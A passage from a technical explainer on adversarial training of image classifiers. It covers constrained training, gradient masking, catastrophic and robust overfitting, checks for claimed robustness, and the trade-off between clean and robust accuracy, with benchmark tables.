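Most of these losses add an accuracy term and a robustness term with a fixed weight between them. The weight has no meaning outside the training run. A developer who needs, say, a robust loss of at most t has to try several weights and see which one delivers it. *Constrained training* takes the requirement itself as input:

minimise the clean loss, subject to robust loss ≤ t

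The usual way to solve such a problem is to adjust the weight μ during training. The algorithm minimises clean loss + μ · (robust loss − t) and, after each step, adds a small multiple of (robust loss − t) to μ, keeping μ at or above zero. Robustness therefore counts for more while the network misses the requirement, and accuracy regains influence once the robust loss falls below t. Updating μ requires no gradient through the network, so this step could use the number of errors under attack, while the update of the network's weights uses a smooth substitute. Either way, the requirement holds only for the attack and images used to check it.

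*Multi-objective* training looks, without setting a limit in advance, for networks on the *Pareto frontier*, where neither accuracy nor robustness can improve unless the other gets worse. One approach compares the gradients of the two losses at every step. For the toy stop sign, they are (−0.186, −0.124) for the clean loss and (−0.157, −0.367) for the worst-case loss. Their dot product, 0.075, is positive, so a small step against either gradient lowers both losses. If it were negative, the algorithm would need a mixture of the two gradients that still lowers both losses. Where no such mixture exists, it must trade one loss for the other. A fixed weight can miss parts of the frontier, because the lowest weighted sum never lies in a section that curves inwards.

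Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, consider a classifier that may decline to answer and leave the decision to a fallback. Their goal is to minimise the error rate among accepted images under attack, provided that the classifier accepts at least a set share of the images. In their benchmark, several forms of adversarial training raised robust accuracy but made the classifier worse at identifying which of its answers were doubtful.

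Their training method again uses a weighted sum, as TRADES does. The network gives each class an amount of evidence α, and each class's probability is its share of the total. PGD searches for the image that changes the logarithms of these amounts most, and the loss includes this change with a weight β. Limiting the change in the logarithms also limits the change in the probabilities. If no logarithm changes by more than 0.1, no class probability can change by more than a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.22. PGD may miss the largest change, so a low loss doesn't prove that the logarithms stay within this limit.

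### The methods compared

K is the number of attack steps, and one pass means one forward and one backward run through the network.

| Method | What it minimises | Tuning weight | Cost per batch | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact robust loss | Highest loss within ε | None besides ε | About 1 pass | Exact on each training image, for a linear classifier only |
| Fixed ℓ1 penalty | Ordinary loss plus size of the weights | λ | About 1 pass | None |
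| Input-gradient penalty | Ordinary loss plus slope at the image | λ | About 2 passes | None |
| Deep Defense | Ordinary loss plus a penalty on short DeepFool changes | λ, c, d | Several DeepFool rounds and backpropagation through them | None |
| MMA | Loss at each image's nearest boundary point | d_max | About K + 2 passes, plus the search for the boundary | None, since PGD may overestimate the distance |
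| TRADES | Ordinary loss plus change of output under attack | 1/λ | About K + 2 passes | A bound in theory for two classes, none for the trained network |
| Interval bounds | Upper limit on the worst-case loss | ε, sometimes a mixing weight | About 2 passes | Proof for each image whose worst score stays on the correct side |
| Cheng's symbolic loss | Overshoot of the output interval beyond the tolerance | Δ, κ, choice of layer | Little more than 1 pass | Proof for features within κ of a training image with zero loss |
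| Constrained training | Clean loss under a limit on robust loss | The limit t | That of the robust loss inside it | The limit holds only as measured during training |

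## Can a network score well on the measure without becoming robust?

Training can lower the loss under attack by moving the decision boundary away from the images or by changing the network so that the attack no longer finds the boundary. Only moving the boundary makes the network more robust. Even when the attack works properly, a gain on the training images may not carry over to new ones.

### When the attack's gradient vanishes

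*Gradient masking* occurs when a network still has errors but its gradients no longer lead attacks to them. A saturated loss can cause this. For example, multiplying the toy classifier's weights by 200 made the slope of the loss vanish.

A step-like function, such as the rounding step in Goodfellow's objection to CLEVER, has the same effect. If software rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before the toy classifier computes its score, the stop sign at (0.6, 0.4) keeps its score of 0.8, but the pixel gradient becomes (0, 0). FGSM multiplies ε by the sign of zero, which is zero, and returns the original image. PGD stays at its random starting point, and at ε = 0.3 only about 0.7% of starting points are errors. The classifier would look robust under both attacks, yet the image (0.3, 0.7) is still within the budget and has a score of −0.1.

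An attacker can get around this by rounding in the forward pass and ignoring the rounding in the backward pass. The gradient is then (−0.620, 0.310) again, and one FGSM step reaches the error. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this technique *backward pass differentiable approximation*. They distinguish masking that a network acquires in training from masking that follows from the design of a defence, which they call *obfuscated gradients*. They describe three forms, each with its own counter-attack:

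- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because of a step-like function or a numerical fault. The attacker substitutes a smooth approximation in the backward pass.
- **Stochastic gradients** arise when a defence changes the image or the network at random. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, much as the sticker attack averaged over many views of the sign.
- **Exploding or vanishing gradients** arise when the defence runs a long loop of calculations before classifying. The attacker rewrites the search in terms of variables that bypass the loop.

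Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The developers of these defences had argued for white-box robustness without offering a proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of them completely and one partly. Some of the results, on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, were:

| Defence | What it does | Accuracy under the developers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
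|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | The same, trained on attacked images | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Rebuilds the image, for example from patches of clean images | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
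| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards more probable ones | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a code, such as 1111110000 for 0.66. These codes have no useful gradient, so the developers built a special attack for them and trained the network on the resulting examples. The network became robust to that attack, but the attack was weak. In a re-test with a stronger one, the network was less accurate than Mądry and colleagues' network, which used no encoding and kept 47% accuracy. The developers' own results had already suggested that their attack was weak, because examples built on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, whereas the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, left it at 80%.

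Athalye and colleagues could not lower the published figures for the two defences that used adversarial training and no such tricks. The problem continued after 2018. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews a 2025 study by Kassis and colleagues of diffusion purification, a defence in which a generative model cleans the image before classification. In that study, the defence's robustness collapsed once the attack computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough of the defence's random choices.

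### Catastrophic overfitting

Masking can also arise during training, without any special component. The clearest case is single-step training, which developers use to save time. It can lead to *catastrophic overfitting*, a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks while accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. The CIFAR-10 network described earlier, with 95.1% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD, is an extreme example. Teymourian and colleagues note that clean accuracy doesn't fall during the collapse and that FGSM accuracy can exceed clean accuracy, so someone who monitors only those two numbers would see an improvement.

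A one-dimensional example shows how this is possible. Let u be the distance along the FGSM direction, from 0 at the original image to 1 at the full budget, and suppose training has given the network the score

s(u) = 1 − 8u(1 − u)

The score is 1 and the loss is 0.313 at both u = 0 and u = 1. FGSM moves directly to u = 1, so it misses the halfway point, where the score is −1 and the loss is 1.313. PGD with steps of a quarter of the budget reaches that point in two steps. Training on FGSM examples lowers the loss only at u = 1, so it never removes the dip in the score between the two ends.

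Teymourian and colleagues found dips of this kind in a real network. They trained it with FGSM at 8/255 and tested it with FGSM at other step sizes. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at the much smaller step of 2/255. They call this *epsilon overfitting*, because the network is robust only to certain step sizes.

The collapse often takes less than one epoch, and most single-step methods can't recover from it. To predict it, Teymourian and colleagues compare the pixel gradients before and after the attack step δ:

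PertAlign = cos( ∇ₓL(x′), ∇ₓL(x′ + δ) )

where x′ is the image with its random starting noise. Like the ratio used in SORA, their training method, the cosine takes almost no extra computation and is 1 if the loss is linear. In the one-dimensional example the gradients point in opposite directions and it is −1. In one CIFAR-10 run, the measure began to fall at about batch 3,775, while the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated only around batch 3,825.

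The first popular remedy was the random start from *Fast is better than free*. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) repeats that paper's claim that training with a random start performs comparably to PGD training, even under strong attacks. But *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that both FGSM with a random start and "free" training can also collapse, and that stopping before the collapse gives an inferior network. The paper proposes *GradAlign*, a penalty that aligns the gradients at nearby points. This prevents the collapse but requires differentiating through a gradient, which uses up part of the time saved.

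Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, simplified GradAlign in two stages. First, they aligned the network's scores instead of its gradients, which halved the training time and gave better results. Then they dropped the alignment and kept only the noise, which they added to the image itself and didn't count as part of the perturbation.

More recent methods vary the size of the step. According to Teymourian and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues (2025) choose the size for each image by comparing the starting noise with the direction of the gradient. SORA uses steps of random length. In the one-dimensional example, such a step would end at a misclassified point 71% of the time, so training would correct the dip. N-FGSM's failure on PathMNIST suggests that noise alone may not be enough on every dataset.

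### Adversarial logit pairing

Multi-step attacks can also give a false result if they stop too early. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed a loss that compares the network's *logits*, its class scores before softmax, on an image x and its attacked version x̃:

adversarial training loss + λ · average of D( f(x), f(x̃) )

D measures the difference between the two lists of scores and is meant to make the network treat both images as the same object. But D is also small if the attack fails to find a damaging image. The toy stop sign has a score of 0.8 before the attack and −0.1 after it, a squared difference of 0.81. With the rounding step in place, FGSM returns the original image and the difference is zero, although the classifier is no more robust. Training can't insert a rounding step, but it can make the loss surface so uneven that a short attack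 fails to find a damaging image.

Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 16/255, compared with 3.9% for PGD training on mixed batches. Their attacks took at most ten steps and aimed at a chosen wrong label.

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested the network that Kannan's team had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy markedly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network gave 98.6% of images the label the attacker had chosen. An untargeted attack lowered accuracy to 0.1%. An ordinary network did about equally badly at this budget, so adversarial logit pairing had mainly slowed the attack. Plots of the loss around test images were bumpier in some places. Kannan's team accepted the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that its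 published figures came from other, unreleased networks.

Engstrom and colleagues also criticise the training objective for including the loss on unaltered images and for using targeted attacks. These attacks lower the loss for one wrong label and may miss a worse change towards another label.

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) examined more networks, including some trained with *logit squeezing*, a method from Kannan's team that penalises large scores and needs less computation. They first ran PGD with its usual settings, then with more and larger steps, and finally from 10,000 random starting points for handwritten digits and 100 for Tiny ImageNet.

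| Data and training method | Usual PGD | More and larger steps | The same, with many starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Digits, adversarial logit pairing on a network trained on clean images | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Digits, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, released logit-pairing network | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
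| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training with logit pairing | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

The released logit-pairing network looks more robust than the adversarially trained one with the usual settings, but it is far less robust under the strongest attack. Pairing seemed to help in some cases. On CIFAR-10, it raised a network's accuracy under the strongest attack from 7.3% to 10.5% when half the training images were adversarial, but Mosbach and colleagues couldn't tell whether the gain was real or came from an uneven loss surface.

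TRADES has a similar term and may share the weakness. According to Talluri, Li and colleagues found in 2025 that TRADES masks gradients for certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and robustness weight. A developer who tunes those settings against a short attack could choose one of these combinations, though the finding doesn't discredit TRADES in general.

### Robust overfitting

In *robust overfitting*, the attack works as intended and the loss on attacked training images keeps falling, but accuracy on attacked test images gets worse. Ordinary training rarely has this problem, so developers usually train for as long as they can. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that doing the same in adversarial training makes the network less robust.

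They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with ε = 8/255 and lowered the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first reduction, the network reached 56.8% accuracy under ten-step PGD. By the end of training this had fallen to 48.6%. The same thing happened on other data, including SVHN, a set of house-number photographs:

| Data | Budget | Best accuracy under attack | Accuracy at the end of training |
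|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 76/255 | 37.0% | 5.2% |

The simplest remedy is *early stopping*, which means keeping the version of the network from before the decline. Much of the apparent advantage of the TRADES loss came from stopping at the right time. Plain PGD training with early stopping reaches 56.8%, about the same as the 56.6% reported for TRADES. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES themselves, its accuracy peaked at 55.9% and ended at 49.4%.

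Lowering the learning rate more gradually did not prevent the decline and gave a lower peak. Penalties on the weights and common ways of varying the training images helped to different degrees, but none did better than early stopping. Extra unlabelled images were a partial exception because they could produce a more robust network at some epochs, though results varied widely from one epoch to the next.

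In theory, a network can fit its attacked training images almost perfectly and still resist attacks on new ones. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and Cao, 2024) proves that infinitely many such networks exist if the classes are well separated and the perturbation budget suits the data. The proof constructs these networks directly, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would find one. The paper also concludes that some gap between robustness on training images and on new images is inevitable.

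### How to check a claimed gain

Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of masked gradients. Together with the cases above, they suggest these checks:

| Check | Suspicious result |
|---|---|
| Run PGD with more steps, other step sizes and many random starts | Accuracy keeps falling |
| Compare FGSM with PGD | FGSM finds more errors than PGD, or accuracy under FGSM exceeds clean accuracy |
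| Try gradient-free attacks, and examples built on another network | They find more errors than white-box attacks |
| Try 100,000 or more random points within the budget | They include errors where gradient attacks found none |
| Raise ε well beyond the intended budget | Accuracy levels off above zero |
| Design an attack for this particular defence | Accuracy falls sharply |
| Test on images that played no part in training or in choosing the network | Accuracy is clearly lower than on the images used to choose it |

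Raising ε is the easiest of these checks. No classifier can stay accurate if an attacker may replace the image with any other. With the rounding step, FGSM leaves the toy stop sign correctly labelled even at ε = 1, where the attacker may choose any image. We can therefore tell that the attack is broken without knowing why.

Gradient-free attacks are useful but not sufficient as tests of robustness. Mosbach and colleagues tested the digit network trained with logit squeezing using SPSA, an attack that estimates slopes by comparing the network's outputs at random nearby points. A single run of SPSA left the network with 54.1% accuracy, while PGD with many starts left it with 5.0%.

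An *adaptive attack* is designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. For example, it might ignore a rounding step in the backward pass. If the developers change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues also recommend combining several attacks image by image, as AutoAttack does. Suppose two attacks each make the network misclassify 30% of the images, with no overlap. Accuracy is 70% under either attack alone, but 40% when counting only images classified correctly under both.

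Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, applied several of these checks to a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained without any adversarial examples. The network contains units that oscillate from random starting states, so they used a version of AutoAttack that averages over random draws. At ε = 8/255, they measured:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
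| None | 86.81% |
| Square Attack, gradient-free | 81.81% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% |
| AutoAttack for randomised networks | 76.63% |
| PGD examples built on another network, a ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

Square Attack found fewer errors than the gradient attacks, and accuracy under PGD changed little between 50 and 100 steps, which are both good signs. But examples built on another network caused more errors than any white-box attack, even though the attacker had less information. The headline figure of 76.63% therefore overestimates robust accuracy, which can't exceed 70.59% on this evidence. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger adaptive attack may lower the accuracy further.

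Choosing when to stop training requires a separate set of images. Rice and colleagues used the same test images to choose their best versions and to measure them, so those figures are slightly optimistic. A developer should instead set aside part of the training data, attack those images after each epoch and keep the version that does best on them, leaving the test images for a single final measurement. In GTSRB, all images of the same physical sign should be set aside together. If some stayed in the training set, the network would be tested on near-copies of images it had already learned, and robust overfitting could go unnoticed.

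## How much ordinary accuracy does robustness cost, and why?

Adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary networks do. On CIFAR-10, the usual benchmark for this comparison, the gap in accuracy has shrunk from almost eight percentage points in 2018 to between one and three for networks that train on millions of artificial images. The gap is still much larger for small networks trained without such images. Researchers disagree about whether the gap is unavoidable or comes from too little data, too small a network or a badly chosen objective.

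### What the benchmarks show

An early worry was that ordinary progress in accuracy had made networks more fragile. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, attacked 18 ImageNet networks, from AlexNet with 56.9% clean accuracy to NASNet with 82.7%. As error rates fell, the size of the change needed to fool a network also fell, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the error rate. One exception, MobileNet-0.50-160, was among the easiest to fool despite having only 59.1% clean accuracy, so low accuracy doesn't make a network robust. All 18 were standard ImageNet classifiers, so the study doesn't show how much adversarial training reduces accuracy.

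Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, 2018) measured how much ordinary accuracy networks lose on CIFAR-10 when trained for robustness. They trained one type of network with PGD at several ℓ∞ budgets and tested each version against attacks at the budget used in its training. With ordinary training, the network's accuracy was 92.20% on clean images and less than 1% under attack at any of these budgets.

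| Training budget | Clean, only adversarial images | Under attack | Clean, half the images unaltered | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 90.13% | 69.10% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 88.27% | 55.60% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 84.72% | 37.56% |

The absence of unaltered images from training explains only part of the loss in clean accuracy. At ε = 8/255, making half of each batch unaltered recovered about five points of clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under attack by more than four. The loss also depends on the task. On handwritten digits, clean accuracy was 99.31% after ordinary training, 99.36% after adversarial training at ε = 0.1, and still 97.37% at ε = 0.3.

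The RobustBench leaderboard of early April 2026 shows how far the CIFAR-10 figures have moved since then. Robust accuracy here is the lowest value that any known attack has produced at 8/255:

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | Ordinary | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | PGD, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
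| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million generated images, 2023 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated images, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The two WideResNet-28-10 entries allow the fairest comparison because they have the same depth and width, which are the two numbers in the name. The robust network mislabels 7.56% of unaltered images and the ordinary one 5.22%, a difference of 2.34 points in clean accuracy.

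A vision transformer, which splits an image into small squares and compares each square with the others, has since done better than any entry in the table. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack. That clean accuracy is higher than the ordinary WideResNet's, but this doesn't show that robustness no longer reduces clean accuracy, because the transformer is a different and larger network and the best ordinary classifiers now get almost every CIFAR-10 test image right.

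On CIFAR-100, clean and robust accuracy are both much lower. The leading RobustBench entry has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy, and Wu and colleagues reach 82.45% and 44.07%.

### Larger budgets and heavier weights

A developer can choose how much clean accuracy to give up, mainly by setting the training budget ε and, in TRADES, the weight 1/λ on the robustness term. Beyond a certain point, giving up more clean accuracy adds almost no robustness.

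*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) gives an example using ReBAT, a 2023 method that combines weight averaging with a gentler reduction of the learning rate. ReBAT's developers also suggest attacking with a larger budget, such as 10/255, after the learning rate first drops. With that change, clean accuracy fell from 82.09% to 77.57%, while accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose only from 50.72% to 50.91%. On the 10,000 test images, that means about 452 more mistakes on unaltered images and 19 fewer under attack. Testing with 20-step PGD instead would have made the gain look larger, at about one point.

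TRADES is based on splitting error into natural error and boundary error, which is the share of images that the network classifies correctly until someone attacks them. Natural error rose by 4.52 points, while boundary error fell by 4.71 points. The larger budget mostly turned images that the network misclassified only under attack into images that it misclassified even without an attack. It may have helped more against attacks larger than 8/255, for which Wang and Liu give no figures.

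Wu and colleagues varied the TRADES weight on a smaller transformer, ViT-B/2:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Right only when unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.21% | 71.22% | 23.99% |
| 3 | 94.35% | 71.31% | 23.04% |
| 4 | 94.07% | 71.06% | 23.01% |
| 5 | 93.39% | 70.98% | 22.41% |
| 6 | 93.07% | 70.69% | 22.38% |

Above a weight of 3, both accuracies fall, because natural error rises faster than boundary error shrinks. A weight of 2 looks better than 3 here, since moving from 2 to 3 lowers clean accuracy by 0.86 points and raises accuracy under attack by 0.09. The right setting depends on the network. Wu and colleagues note that earlier work on WideResNets found the highest robust accuracy at a weight of 5.

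### A task with a provable trade-off

These measurements don't explain why there is a cost at all. Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial task in which they could prove that no classifier avoids it. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numbers called features:

- The strong feature x₁ equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of the d weak features comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

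With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time, but averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise, and the average has the right sign 99.87% of the time. Ordinary training therefore favours the weak features.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature. This moves each weak feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, the mean for the other class, so the average of the weak features has the right sign only 0.13% of the time. The same budget is far too small to change the strong feature from 1 to −1.

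The bound applies to every possible classifier. Let u be its error rate on unaltered examples whose strong feature is right, and v its error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong. If its clean error is at most δ, then

pu + (1 − p)v ≤ δ

Now consider an attacked example of class +1 whose strong feature is right. It has x₁ = +1 and weak features typical of class −1, so it looks exactly like an unaltered example of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier has to treat the two alike. It mislabels a share v of the unaltered ones as +1, so it gives the correct label +1 to only a share v of the attacked ones. By the same reasoning, it correctly labels a share u of the attacked examples whose strong feature is wrong. Hence

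accuracy under attack = pv + (1 − p)u

Since p is at least one half, p/(1 − p) is at least 1, and

pv + (1 − p)u ≤ p/(1 − p) · [(1 − p)v + pu] ≤ p/(1 − p) · δ

With p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 1% clean error has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

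A classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves the results in the last row. One that uses the strong feature for a random fifth of the examples and the weak average for the rest achieves results very close to those in the first row.

Adversarial training produces the classifier that uses only the strong feature. A positive weight w on a weak feature adds ηw to the average margin, but the attacker can subtract εw = 2ηw. Any positive weight therefore lowers the average margin under attack, so the best weight is zero. Tsipras and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier with a standard loss. With ordinary training, the same type of classifier has over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy.

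A linear classifier that separates handwritten fives from sevens showed a similar pattern. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while adversarial training used only pixels whose correlation exceeded a threshold. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training did. Adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness.

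### Are real classes far enough apart?

The proof assumes that an attacker can make examples of one class look exactly like examples of another. Yang and colleagues argued in 2020 that this assumption doesn't hold for real images. On CIFAR-10, they found that the closest images from different classes are about 0.2 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change each image by at most 0.031, so even changing both images can't make them identical.

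If all images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. One such classifier gives each image the label of the nearest known image. An image changed by at most ε is still closer to its original than to any image of another class, so its label stays the same. On this view, the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods and networks, not from the task.

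However, the distances between sampled images can't settle the question. In the artificial task above, two examples of different classes typically differ by more than 5 in at least one of their 10,000 noisy features, while 2ε is 0.12. A large sample from that task would therefore pass the separation test, even though the trade-off there is certain. The test shows that a classifier can fit the sampled images robustly, but the bound applies to new images. A nearest-image rule also does badly on new CIFAR-10 photographs, because two pictures of the same kind of object can differ in almost every pixel.

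Human vision is better evidence for the view of Yang and colleagues, since people recognise these objects and hardly notice such small changes. Tsipras and colleagues accept that a perfect classifier may exist for real images, but argue that networks may still depend on fragile features for some of their accuracy, and that networks lose this accuracy when training makes those features useless. They add that some networks beat people on certain benchmarks, possibly by using features that people ignore.

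### Too little data

Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that robustness can require more training images even when accuracy and robustness don't conflict. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) restates the 2018 model, in which images of class +1 are a fixed pattern θ\* plus random noise, and images of class −1 are the reverse pattern plus noise.

Suppose the pattern consists of 10,000 values of +1 or −1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. A learner that has seen one labelled image of class +1 can use that image as its weights. For a new image of the same class, the score averages 10,000 and varies by about 1,000, so it almost never has the wrong sign. An attacker with ε = 0.5 lowers the score by 0.5‖w‖₁. The noise in the learner's weights raises ‖w‖₁ to about 25,000, so the score drops by about 12,600 and almost every label flips. With the true pattern as weights,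 ‖w‖₁ is 10,000, the score drops by 5,000, and almost every label stays correct.

The noise in the weights mostly cancels when the learner scores a new image, but the attacker can exploit each noisy weight separately. Averaging ten labelled images reduces ‖w‖₁ to about 11,400 and leaves a score of about 4,300 after the attack. In this example, one labelled image is enough for clean accuracy, but robustness takes several. Wang and colleagues prove that this difference grows with the number of pixels, and that unlabelled images can make up the difference.

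This explains why robust accuracy on new images is low, but not why clean accuracy falls, since the same weights are best for both kinds of accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues showed that adding altered images with correct labels can make a network less accurate on unaltered ones when data are scarce, even if a perfect classifier exists.

A three-pixel example shows how adversarial training can reduce ordinary accuracy. Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂, the third pixel is irrelevant, and training finds the smallest weights that fit the data. Only the first pixel varies in the training images, so ordinary training gives weights of (1, 0, 0). Now add an altered image in which the first pixel rises by some amount and the other two fall by the same amount. The correct output doesn't change, and the smallest weights that fit all the images are (1, 0.5, 0.5). The second weight is now closer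 to its correct value of 1, but the third has moved away from its correct value of 0. If the third pixel has ten times the variance of the second in new images, the mean squared error rises from the second pixel's variance to 2.75 times that variance.

Unlabelled images can fix this. The ordinary network, with weights (1, 0, 0), correctly ignores the third pixel. If that network labels images in which the third pixel varies, adding them to adversarial training produces the weights (1, 1, 0), which is the correct rule.

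Tsipras and colleagues found that with few training images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, especially on handwritten digits, and that it lowered accuracy only as the training set grew. This seems to contradict the data explanation, since a loss of accuracy caused by scarce data should be largest for small training sets. The finding and the explanation can both be true. With very few images, the attacks work like additional training data. As the set grows, ordinary training may at first gain more from each new image, until it has few errors left to remove and adversarial training begins to catch up. Adding training images to CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000, would test this.

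### Adding real and generated images

RobustBench lists several versions of one large network, WideResNet-70-16, that differ mainly in their training images:

| Images used besides CIFAR-10 | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Extra real images | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 1 million generated images | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million generated images | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
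| 50 million images from a better generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

In the first two rows, which come from the same paper, the extra images raised clean accuracy by 5.81 points and robust accuracy by 8.73 points. More data therefore made the loss in clean accuracy smaller without reducing robustness, which supports the data explanation for at least a large part of that loss.

The other rows show that the quality of generated images matters as well as their number. Going from 1 million to 100 million images in 2021 added only 0.20 points of clean accuracy and 1.90 of robust accuracy. A better diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, added 4.51 points of clean accuracy and 4.59 of robust accuracy with half as many images. These entries come from different papers, so other changes in training may account for some of the gain.

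Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images while keeping the network and the length of training fixed. Trained only on real CIFAR-10 images, their transformer had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. With 10% generated images, clean accuracy rose to 88.89%. The most robust mixture, with 90% generated images, gave 94.40% clean accuracy and 73.77% under attack. Training on generated images alone gave nearly the same results, 94.41% and 73.56%.

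Artificial images help, even though the generator learned only from the same 50,000 photographs, because it can produce endless variations that the network can't memorise as it would a small training set. Robust overfitting is therefore much less of a problem. Wu and colleagues trained for thousands of epochs and used the final version of the network, without early stopping.

### Larger networks and labels that stop being true

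A network may also be too simple to be both accurate and robust, even when the data allow both. Suppose a classifier must separate two stop signs at (0.2, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.4) from another sign at (0.5, 0.5). A horizontal line at x₂ = 0.45 labels all three correctly, but with ε = 0.1, an attacker can push each of them across it. The classes are 0.3 apart, more than 2ε, so a robust classifier exists. However, its boundary must bend around the middle sign. A straight boundary that withstands the attack on two of the signs must mislabel the third, even when it is unaltered.

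Networks of four sizes, all from a 2021 paper and trained with 1 million generated images, show the effect on CIFAR-10. The figures again come from RobustBench:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 83.53% | 56.66% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 88.50% | 64.58% |

Ordinary and robust accuracy both rise with network size, but the gains eventually shrink. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports that larger networks have also produced strong results on ImageNet.

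In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) worked out how robustness on CIFAR-10 depends on network size, the number of training images and the quality of generated images. They found that leading methods used more computation than their level of robustness required. Their best network, a WideResNet-94-16, reached 73.71% robust accuracy.

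Researchers have since found it hard to improve on that figure. The 2024 method MeanSparse modified the same network after training and scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the modification reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's score. Wu and colleagues' 74.97% is a more convincing gain, though it took a great deal of computation. Their ViT-B/2 reached 71.31% after 2,000 epochs and 72.52% after 6,000. The larger ViT-L/2 reached 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000. At the speed they report, and with 50,000 images per epoch, the 10,000-epoch run would take about 43 hours on a large cluster of specialised chips. Clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy at each of these steps.

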